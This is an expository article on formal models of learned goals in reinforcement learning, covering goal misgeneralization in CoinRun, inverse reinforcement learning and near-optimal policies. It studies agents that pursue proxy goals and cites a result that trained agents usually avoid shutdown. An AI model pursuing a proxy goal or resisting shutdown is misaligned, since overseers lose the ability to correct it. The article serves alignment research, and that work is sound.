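# Optimal learners and partially trained networks in formal models of learned goals

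## Formal models of learned goals and what they assume about training

A formal model of learned goals is a mathematical account of what an AI system will try to achieve after training. Designers usually specify how to score behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, and an automatic procedure adjusts a neural network until it scores well. Several quite different goals may fit the same scores, so researchers study which of them the finished system will act on in situations that training did not include. To prove theorems about this, they usually assume that training reaches the highest possible score, that the finished system pursues its goal without mistakes, or both. Real networks are trained with limited resources and generally meet neither assumption.

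### Reinforcement learning as a choice among policies

Most of these models belong to reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves from its current state to a new one. A reward function determines the reward for each step. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in current systems a neural network computes it.

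The return of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R in the standard way:

V(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, a common choice, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 if it arrives after 100 steps and about 0.61 after 500, so the best policy reaches rewards quickly. The regret of a policy π is the highest expected return any policy can achieve minus V(π), the expected return of π.

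In this view, training is a choice among policies, and ideal training picks one with zero regret. Often many policies have zero regret. If two policies act alike in every situation that training produces, they have the same training return even if they act differently everywhere else, and further optimization on that return cannot distinguish between them.

Regret measures distance from the best possible outcome, which makes it a poor guide to harm. A policy can fall well short of the best and still leave people better off than if nobody had deployed it. For this reason, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to theory that judges policies only against the optimum.

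Finding the best policy directly is infeasible for anything as large as a video game, so practitioners improve a policy gradually. In policy gradient methods, the program plays a batch of episodes, drawing its actions from the current probabilities. For each action, it compares the reward that followed with the reward it had predicted, then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with better outcomes than predicted more probable. It then repeats the process with another batch. In "actor-critic" versions, one output of the network (the actor) gives the action probabilities and another (the critic) gives the predictions. The procedure never checks whether a better policy exists, and it commonly ends after a set number of steps.

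The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets while its weights are still changing, and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is what it meets afterwards. A policy can have zero regret on one distribution and high regret on the other.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the agent touches an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so there is no practical limit to their number.

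Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on levels that differed only in that the coin was moved to a random reachable place. The agent dodged enemies and jumped gaps as well as before, but it ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it, and carried on to the right-hand end of the level. The designers intended the agent to get the coin, but it behaved as if its goal was to reach the end. Reaching the end is a proxy goal, meaning a different reward function that favours the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations. Acting competently in new situations but towards a goal other than the intended one is now called goal misgeneralization, the name the group adopted when it revised the paper in 2022.

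Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the result on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a crude policy that cycles between "right", "right and up" and "right and down". The trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it went on jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent that the same group later trained to go for the coin collected it in 71.70% of such levels, so the standard agent fell at least 12 percentage points short of what was achievable. The standard agent's goal could be identified only by comparing its success rate with the crude policy's and watching it play.

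Koch and colleagues also varied the training by placing the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. They then tested each agent with the coin always placed at random. The agents ignored the coin less often as the percentage rose. Judging by the published chart, the failure rate at 2% was roughly a third of the rate at 0%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

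With no random coins, "run to the end" is a perfect policy for the training levels, so the failure would occur even if training had found an exact optimum. With 2% random coins, some levels place the coin behind the agent. These are distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal, so a policy that ignores the coin there has some regret in training. The failures that remained at 2% therefore came from a policy that had not reached the optimum or had not carried it over to unfamiliar levels.

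### Telling a goal from a habit

An agent can get a low return because it pursues the wrong goal or because it pursues no goal at all, like a broken agent that runs into walls. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022 revision) separates these cases by comparing two explanations of the same behaviour. One is a mixture of "agents", policies that pursue some reward function. The other is a mixture of "devices", rules that map observations directly to actions. For a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, p_agt(τ) is its probability if the policy is goal-directed, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the policy is not. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy gets a low return in the test environment (the definition sets no threshold for "low") and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories the policy produces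 there.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) aims to formalize the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by what they seem to want. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("start heating when it is too cold") takes about as few words to describe as its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The network that picks moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a huge list of weights when described as a device, while "it wants to win at Go" predicts a great deal in a few words.

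The agents in the mixture need not be perfect. For each candidate reward function R, one first works out the best actions in every state. The agent then takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε in advance, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1, and then over the candidate goals with prior weights η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) ∫ p_ε(τ | R) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1

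This method can tolerate scattered mistakes if the record is long enough. Suppose each state offers four moves, exactly one of which is best for the goal, and the record is 20 moves long. Averaging over ε, the probability of a record with k errors is (1/3)ᵏ divided by 21 times the number of ways to place k errors among 20 moves. This is about 0.05 for no errors and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ for five, which is still some 14,000 times the probability that a random mover would produce the same record. If there are 400 candidate goals with equal prior weight, the odds shrink to about 35 to 1 in favour of the goal. With ten errors, the odds are about 80 to 1 against it. But with 100 errors in 200 moves, the same error rate, they are hundreds of millions to one in its favour.

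The formula does not fit clustered mistakes well, because it treats every error as an independent slip and all wrong moves as equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the standard agent stayed on the left and would not go near the monsters, although it had to pass them to reach the end. It stood still for hundreds of steps, which does not look like a series of independent slips. A device with the rule "monster ahead, stay put" explains this behaviour simply, so the definition would count the episode as incompetence, even for an agent that heads right in every other level. The definition therefore relaxes the assumption of perfect pursuit only by adding independent random errors to it.

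The published test of the definition does not cover this weakness, because it includes no policy of middling skill, such as a half-trained network would supply. Koch and colleagues report the test in the 2022 revision, using a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent walks towards a goal square. Trajectories that went straight to the old position of a goal that had moved were correctly assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, as were trajectories that found the goal wherever it was. A walker that knew only one memorised route, and moved at random until it stumbled on that route, was correctly assigned 0.0674. But the goal-directed trajectories were all shortest paths, and the incompetent ones were mostly random.

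A further experiment in the revised paper casts doubt on whether the CoinRun network has a single goal. Its critic gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, which fits the goal "reach the end". The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor behaved as if the goal were to move right, while the critic's values fit the goal of reaching the wall.

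### Goals that fit the training

Another way to model learned goals is to ask which goals are consistent with an agent's behaviour in training before considering its behaviour in new situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) divides the states of the environment into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. It defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions under which, in every visited state, the action the trained agent would choose has the highest expected reward.

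In one CoinRun training state, the agent stands before a pit, with the coin beyond it at the far end of the level. Jumping to the right is best whether the reward is for the coin or for reaching the end, because the coin is at the end. The two rewards also favour the same action in every other training state, so both reward functions belong to the set. The best action would differ in a state with the coin behind the agent, where only the coin reward makes turning back best. Training never visited such a state, so the intended goal lacks identifiability, meaning that the available behaviour does not single it out.

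The set also includes a reward function that is zero everywhere, since it makes every action equally good. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that swapping the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect whether a reward function belongs to the set, and their result that trained agents will usually avoid shutdown depends on this assumption. To make predictions from the set, they assume that training picks one member uniformly at random. That is a strong assumption about inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions before or instead of others that fit equally well. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent learned its proxy because "move right" is so simple in terms of actions. If so, the selection was far from uniform.

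Krakovna and Kramar's model assumes perfect training, because it defines the training algorithm as one that produces an optimal policy on the training data. They leave this assumption out of their closing list of simplifying assumptions, which includes that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative and that the discount factor is high.

Applying the definition to a real network's actions can exclude sensible goals from the set. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed the failures of a well-trained CoinRun network. In one of them, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, and so stepped off a box and onto an enemy. That was not the best action, whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level. If such a state is among the training states, this one mistake removes both reward functions from the set, while the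 reward function that is zero everywhere stays in. The obvious repair is to require only that the trained agent's actions be close to the best. That brings back the two sensible goals, but it also admits goals that fit the training behaviour only roughly, and their number depends on how far from the best the actions may be.

### Two kinds of optimality

Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that makes both simplifications explicit. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ another one. In the training environments, the agent's policy is close to the policy that maximises R′, which is close to the one that maximises R. In the test environments, the agent's policy is still close to the one that maximises R′, but that policy is no longer close to the one that maximises R. The two claims need separate names because the comparison with R in training concerns how well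 training worked, while the comparison with R′ in the test concerns how well the finished system pursues whatever goal it has.

A policy is training-optimal if it gets the highest possible return on the training distribution. A system is goal-optimal if, in every situation, it acts in the way that best serves its learned goal.

A policy can be training-optimal without being goal-optimal. A table that stores the right sequence of button presses for each of 100 CoinRun levels would be optimal on those levels. It would have no entries for any other level, and it makes little sense to ask what goal it is pursuing. A network that Hilton and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 100 levels comes close to this. It completed 99.96% of those levels but only 61.81% of new ones. The coin was at the far right in the new levels as well, so confusion between the coin and the end of the level cannot explain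 the drop. The network was not reliably good at pursuing either goal outside training.

In the reverse case, an agent is goal-optimal but not training-optimal, which can happen with only a few random coins. Suppose 2% of the training levels have the coin in a random place, and an agent whose goal is the end of the level reaches it every time. The agent is not training-optimal because it misses some of the coins. If it bumps into the coin by accident in about 59% of the random levels, as the agent of Armstrong and colleagues did, it misses the coin in about 0.8% of all training levels. The network of Hilton and colleagues, which was trained much more thoroughly, for about 2 billion steps, still failed in around 0.5% of levels with every coin in its usual place. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can therefore lose about as much return in training as one that pursues the right goal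 with occasional mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build their theorems on ε-optimal policies, those with a return within ε of the best achievable, which allow this ambiguity between a wrong goal and imperfect pursuit of the right one.

The two assumptions also play different roles in an argument. Training-optimality narrows the goals a system could have by ruling out every goal that would have led it to earn less reward in training. Goal-optimality lets us predict from a system's goal how it will behave in situations where nobody has tested it. An alarming result may depend on only one of these assumptions.

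### How real networks fall short

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to be easy, so that with enough levels and training time their algorithms would learn a near-optimal policy for all of its levels. Networks trained on it still fall short of the optimum, for reasons that require different remedies.

Sometimes the network cannot represent the best policy. The network that Hilton and colleagues studied takes a single image of 64 × 64 pixels as input and has no memory. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent drifted too far to the right in mid-air while the saw was hidden. When the saw reappeared, the agent could no longer avoid it. A player who remembered the previous half-second would have avoided the saw. More training would not give this network a memory, so the best policy it can represent is worse than the best possible policy. A theorem about the maximum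 over all policies therefore does not apply to it without modification.

A trained network may also fall short of the optimum because the optimization has not finished. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study approximately optimal policies because training has finite optimization power and will not always find an exact optimum. Part of the gap is deliberate. The settings that Koch and colleagues list include a small "entropy bonus", which rewards the network for keeping its choice of actions somewhat random, so training does not maximize exactly the return. Hilton and colleagues found that when their agent died, an unlucky draw from its action probabilities was often partly to blame.

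The remaining trouble lies with experience. A policy gradient can only make more probable the actions that the agent has tried. An agent that always runs past a coin and never turns round will not find out that turning round pays, even in a level where it does. The data can also be too thin to show what a good general policy would look like. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels and tested each on new ones:

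| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96% | 61.81% |
| 1,000 | 99.67% | 74.93% |
| 10,000 | 99.47% | 97.53% |
| 100,000 | 99.57% | 99.25% |

These figures come from the first of two runs, and the second gave similar results. The network with the best training score is by far the worst on new levels. Networks trained on more levels were slightly further from optimal in training but far better at reaching the coin in unfamiliar levels. The accuracy of a formal model of learned goals therefore depends on the kind of limitation a network has, and not only on its distance from the optimum. A network without memory errs in particular situations, a partially trained one may err in almost any situation, and one with too little experience may show no fault until it leaves the training distribution.

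Readers of any formal result about learned goals therefore need to know which of the two assumptions its proof uses, and whether its conclusion becomes weaker, stronger or different when a real network does not meet that assumption.

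## Inferring a goal from optimal, noisy and half-trained behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised it in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions for building capable agents. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the underlying question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal control policies reveal the costs they minimise. A copy of an agent's policy is enough to imitate the agent in a familiar environment, but predicting what it will do in a changed environment requires its reward function.

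To infer an agent's goal, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its reward function into a policy. In most models, the agent either is optimal or makes mistakes of a particular kind.

### Optimal behaviour

If an agent is optimal and the observer has seen what it does in every state, the observer knows a best action in each state, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. If the agent always turns right at a fork, the right-hand path may be worth a hundredth of a point more than the left, or a thousand points more. The two may even be worth the same, because a reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, as it does in the training-compatible goal set of Krakovna and Kramar. Ng and Russell, as Cao and colleagues summarise their method, picked the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies.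 The observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer that reward function to the others that fit.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the rewards that fit an optimal agent's behaviour. It also assumes that the agent takes every best action some of the time, which excludes the zero reward unless the agent tries every action. The observer can still give each state any value, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. This method yields every reward function with the same optimal policies and no others.

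Part of this freedom remains even when the data are much richer. Potential shaping changes a reward function R₁ into another, R₂, by the rule

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. In a corridor with a coin at the end and no discounting, Φ could be minus the number of squares left to the coin. The added term would then be 1 for each step towards the coin and −1 for each step back. Steps back cancel the extra steps forward, so an agent that starts ten squares away would get a total of 10 from this term by the time it reached the coin, however much it wandered first. The term therefore gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in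 every environment.

### Noisy behaviour with known noise

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent chooses better actions. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal agent.

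If two actions differ in value by Δ, the log-odds of choosing the better one are βΔ. With β = 1, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when the gap is 2. Because the agent makes worse mistakes less often, an observer who knows β can infer the size of the gap from how often the agent errs. Random errors in the model of Orseau and colleagues don't reveal the size of the gap, because every wrong action is equally likely, no matter how much value it loses.

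Relaxing optimality in this way makes the goal easier to identify. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, an action that leads to either of two squares with equal chance might give a reward of 1 in both, or 2 in one and 0 in the other. Neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution affects how the reward function ranks policies by expected return.

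Cao and colleagues obtain a similar result for an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its action choices. They show that the reward functions consistent with an observed policy π are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. A count of unknowns explains the form. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies three independent numbers per state, since the four probabilities add up to 1, so 100 unknowns remain, one for each state. If the observer also sees the agent act on the same reward under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, only an additive constant remains unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with an earlier version from 2002.

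These results are weaker for new environments, the ones that matter for goal misgeneralization. If rewards can depend on the state the agent reaches, S′-redistribution becomes harmful once the probabilities of reaching each state change. Skalse and colleagues show that the inferred reward can then be arbitrarily wrong for every action whose outcome probabilities differ from the original environment's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats a harder version of the problem, in which the observer is also unsure how the agent believes the world works.

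### When the degree of rationality is unknown

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. The observer sees the resulting policy and has to infer both.

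Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Seeing the agent in more environments reduces the ambiguity left by optimal behaviour, but more observation does not necessarily help here. If an observer acts on the agent's behalf, then whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

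Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that preferring simplicity favours useless explanations. One is that the agent has zero reward and its planner simply contains its policy. Another is that the agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does. Both are about as short as any explanation can be. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the reward function and the planner are both reversed. For example, an agent that wants the coin and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates the coin and plans as badly as possible.

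Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about mirror images, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones. They base the conjecture on how intricate and variable human judgements of bias are. The mirror-image result is enough on its own to show that simplicity cannot identify the goal. Relaxing optimality without saying what replaces it therefore strengthens the worry that goals are unidentifiable. The observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply. Engineers who trained a network know the algorithm that adjusted its weights, but not the planner, which is how those weights now turn a goal into behaviour.

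### Inference from the wrong model

In practice, an observer's model of the agent's behaviour is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. No error is harmless if the observer assumes the agent is optimal. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the agent must actually be Boltzmann-rational, and the observer can be wrong only about β.

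An observer who assumes the wrong β still recovers the right reward function, but on the wrong scale, because behaviour depends only on β times the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact and shows that the return lost through such a mismatch grows at most with the square of the relative error. But the argument requires β to be the same in every state.

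Errors in the observer's assumed discount factor are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for all reward functions, and two reward functions 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common. The same is true of errors about how the environment responds to actions.

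They also prove that under the Boltzmann model, a tiny change in the observed policy can change the inferred reward by almost the maximum possible amount. An agent with a faint preference for left and one with a faint preference for right both act nearly at random, so a slight disturbance makes one look like the other. These are worst cases. Strong preferences can be inferred more reliably, and restricting the candidate reward functions may exclude the bad cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments from 2021 in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved. But a good fit gives little assurance that the inferred reward is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still yields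 a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's own.

### A half-trained choice between two actions

A half-trained network makes mistakes because training has not yet removed them, whereas Boltzmann noise is a fixed property of an agent. A small example shows how much this difference matters. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and the reward for A is higher by Δ. Its softmax policy has two adjustable parameters, θ_A and θ_B, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ_A − θ_B is the log-odds of choosing A. Training starts at even odds, z = 0, and uses the exact policy gradient, so it involves no randomness.

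The expected reward is pΔ plus a constant. Its gradient raises θ_A at the rate p(1 − p)Δ and lowers θ_B at the same rate. With a unit step rate and t for the amount of training, the log-odds obey

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ = Δ/(1 + cosh z)

Multiplying through by 1 + cosh z and integrating from z = 0 gives

z + sinh z = Δt

At z = 2, where the agent chooses A 88% of the time, the left side is 2 + 3.63 = 5.63. An agent with Δ = 1 reaches this point at t ≈ 5.6, and an agent with Δ = 0.1 reaches it at t ≈ 56. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 infers a gap of 2 for both. A different β would change the inferred gap, but it would still be the same for both agents. Their preferences differ tenfold, and the inferred gaps match only because the second agent trained ten times as long.

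The regret is Δ(1 − p) = Δ/(1 + e^z). Late in training, sinh z is close to e^z/2 and z is small by comparison, so e^z ≈ 2Δt and the regret is about Δ/(2Δt) = 1/(2t). It then depends on training time and hardly at all on the gap Δ, because a larger gap increases the regret from each mistake but training removes such mistakes proportionally faster. This regret keeps falling as training continues, whereas the regret of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β never falls.

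The next table shows two choices trained side by side for the same time. The inferred ratio is how many times larger the first gap looks than the second to a Boltzmann observer. The true ratio is 10.

| t | Chooses A, Δ = 1 | Chooses A, Δ = 0.1 | Inferred ratio | Regret, Δ = 1 | Regret, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 51% | 9.8 | 0.380 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 94% | 62% | 5.5 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
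| 100 | 99.5% | 94% | 2.0 | 0.0052 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 1.4 | 0.00050 | 0.00052 |

At the start, z ≈ Δt/2, so the agent behaves like a Boltzmann-rational one with β = t/2 and the observer gets the ratio right. Later, z ≈ ln(2Δt), so the log-odds grow only with the logarithm of the gap. No single β then fits both choices, and the error is no longer a harmless mistake of scale.

Whether the noise in half-trained behaviour resembles Boltzmann noise also depends on the training algorithm. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities, gives z = Δt in this problem, which is exactly Boltzmann-rational behaviour with β = t.

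When an agent makes a single decision and starts training at even odds, the better action is always the more likely one, so a Boltzmann observer at least learns which action is best. With two decisions in a row, the observer can get even this wrong. Suppose the agent chooses between a door with a reward of 0.9 and a corridor with two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other with none. The best plan is to take the corridor and then the rewarded exit. But an untrained agent picks the right exit only half the time, so its expected reward from the corridor is 0.5, and the gradient pushes it towards the door. Under the same exact training from even odds, the agent's rate of choosing the corridor falls to 25% at t ≈ 22 and recovers to 50% only at t ≈ 71. Until then, a Boltzmann observer wrongly concludes that the door has a higher reward than the best exit, because it mistakes the agent's inability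 to choose exits reliably for a preference for the door.

### Observers who model the learning

An observer could instead model the training itself. In the two-action problem, an observer who knows the update rule, the starting odds and t can compute the gap as (z + sinh z)/t. If t is unknown but the same for several choices, the observer can still compute the ratios of their gaps, which is as much as a Boltzmann observer learns without knowing β.

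But the observer needs to know the starting odds. Suppose the agent began by choosing A 95% of the time (z = 3) and B is better by 1. After t ≈ 7.4 it still chooses A 88% of the time. Without the starting odds, a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) is therefore consistent with a preference in either direction. Two checkpoints with a known amount of training between them are enough to determine the direction. The observer also needs to know how often each choice came up in training. A choice that arises a tenth as often trains a tenth as fast, so a large difference in value in a rare situation looks like a small one in a common situation.

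Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, developed this approach for larger problems. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and look for the weights whose policy gradient best matches the observed changes in the learner's parameters. If the observer knows the parameters and the step sizes, and the changes are varied enough, a formula gives the weights directly. If the step sizes are unknown, the overall scale of the reward can't be recovered, because the step sizes appear only multiplied by the reward, like Δt in the example. They also require the step sizes to be positive, which excludes the mirror-image learner that has the opposite reward and moves down its gradient. This normative assumption is safe for a network whose training code is available.

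An observer who sees only actions must first estimate the policy at each stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies this case for a standard policy gradient method and assumes that the learning rate is small and known to the observer. Methods of this kind work while the agent is still improving, because at the optimum the gradient is zero and the updates carry no information. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is best suited to agents that have reached the optimum.

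An observer who knows that the agent is learning, but not how, can infer much less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers "no-regret" learners, whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the best action well enough by guessing the learner's most recent action, but no method can guarantee to recover the rest of the reward function. For example, a learner that always takes the same action has no regret whether only that action is rewarded or all actions are rewarded equally. The two-action agent is also a no-regret learner, since its total regret grows only like half the logarithm of t. The observer can recover its gap only because they know the update rule.

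Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, in a setting with a single state. The learner's reward estimates converge to the truth, and it chooses among actions with Boltzmann noise of a known, fixed β. An observer can therefore infer the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, with an average error that shrinks over time. This guarantee requires the noise to persist, so it doesn't cover the two-action agent, which keeps becoming more reliable.

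Another option is to limit the size of the mistakes without modelling them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward function under which each observed agent is ε-optimal, for an ε that the observer declares in advance. If enough imperfect agents err in suitably different ways, the remaining rewards also fit the unseen optimal agent, at least approximately. Kim and colleagues show that an estimator based on Boltzmann-type noise can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data where their own error bound is arbitrarily small.

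In the two-action problem, ε can be set from the training time t, because the regret never exceeds about 0.67/t for any gap. If an agent chooses A 88% of the time at t = 5.6, the gap could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 1.0. If it chooses A equally often at t = 56, the range is −0.014 to 0.10. Knowing how long the agent trained therefore limits how strong its preference can be, but the agent could still be indifferent or slightly prefer B. Kim and colleagues find that indifference can't be ruled out in general either, since a constant reward always satisfies their constraints.

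For a trained network, a learning-aware observer recovers the reward that drove the updates, which the designers usually know already. When every coin in CoinRun is at the end of the level, rewards for the coin and for reaching the end produce identical updates, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching the training. If a few coins are placed at random, the updates favour the coin reward, and an observer with enough data would correctly infer it. The network could still run past many of the displaced coins, because the reward behind its updates need not be the goal that best predicts what it does next.

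## Near-optimal policies when corrective situations are rare

Placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun levels creates only a weak incentive to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level, because an agent that ignores the coin loses reward only in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask when this incentive is too weak to rule out the proxy goal of reaching the end of the level. For ordinary training, the answer depends on how the share of such levels compares with how far the trained policy falls short of optimal reward. They also analyse a training objective under which the share should not matter.

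### Levels in which the goals come apart

In the model, an environment is a collection of levels, and the policy can observe which level it is in. One example is a mouse in a maze. The intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training in that level never penalizes a policy that is optimal for the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal more than C below the maximum. When the cheese is elsewhere, such a policy can send the mouse straight to the corner and keep it there until time runs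 out.

The word "some" matters when several policies are equally good for the proxy goal. If walls seal off the corner, every policy is equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese, so the definition counts the level as distinguishing even though a mouse that pursues the corner might happen to reach the cheese. Levels in which pursuing the proxy does worse on the true goal, but never by more than C, belong to neither class, and the model leaves them out.

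In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β, with the rest again non-distinguishing. The original CoinRun experiment had α = 0, and the worrying cases have α near 0 and β near 1.

The designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels are distinguishing. But the model assumes that they can train in distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward in those levels correctly reflects the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

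### How a small tolerance readmits the proxy goal

Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises expected return over a fixed mix of levels, and applies when returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best expected return in training but, in deployment, earns the highest possible proxy return and falls more than βC short of the best intended return.

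The proof builds this policy level by level. In each non-distinguishing level, the policy follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy, which by definition loses nothing there. In each distinguishing level, it follows one that loses more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, and the loss in each is at most 1, so the training regret is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

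Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.9, and that the best return is 1 in every level. Then 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing. If the proxy policy earns 0.05 in distinguishing levels, its training return is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9905. Its regret is 0.0095, less than half the tolerance. The next table compares the proxy policy with policies that pursue the intended goal but have some chance, in any level, of failing and earning nothing.

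| Policy | Training return | Within 0.02 of the best? | Deployment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, no mistakes | 1.0000 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Proxy goal, no mistakes | 0.9905 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Intended goal, 2% chance of failure | 0.9800 | Yes | 0.98 |
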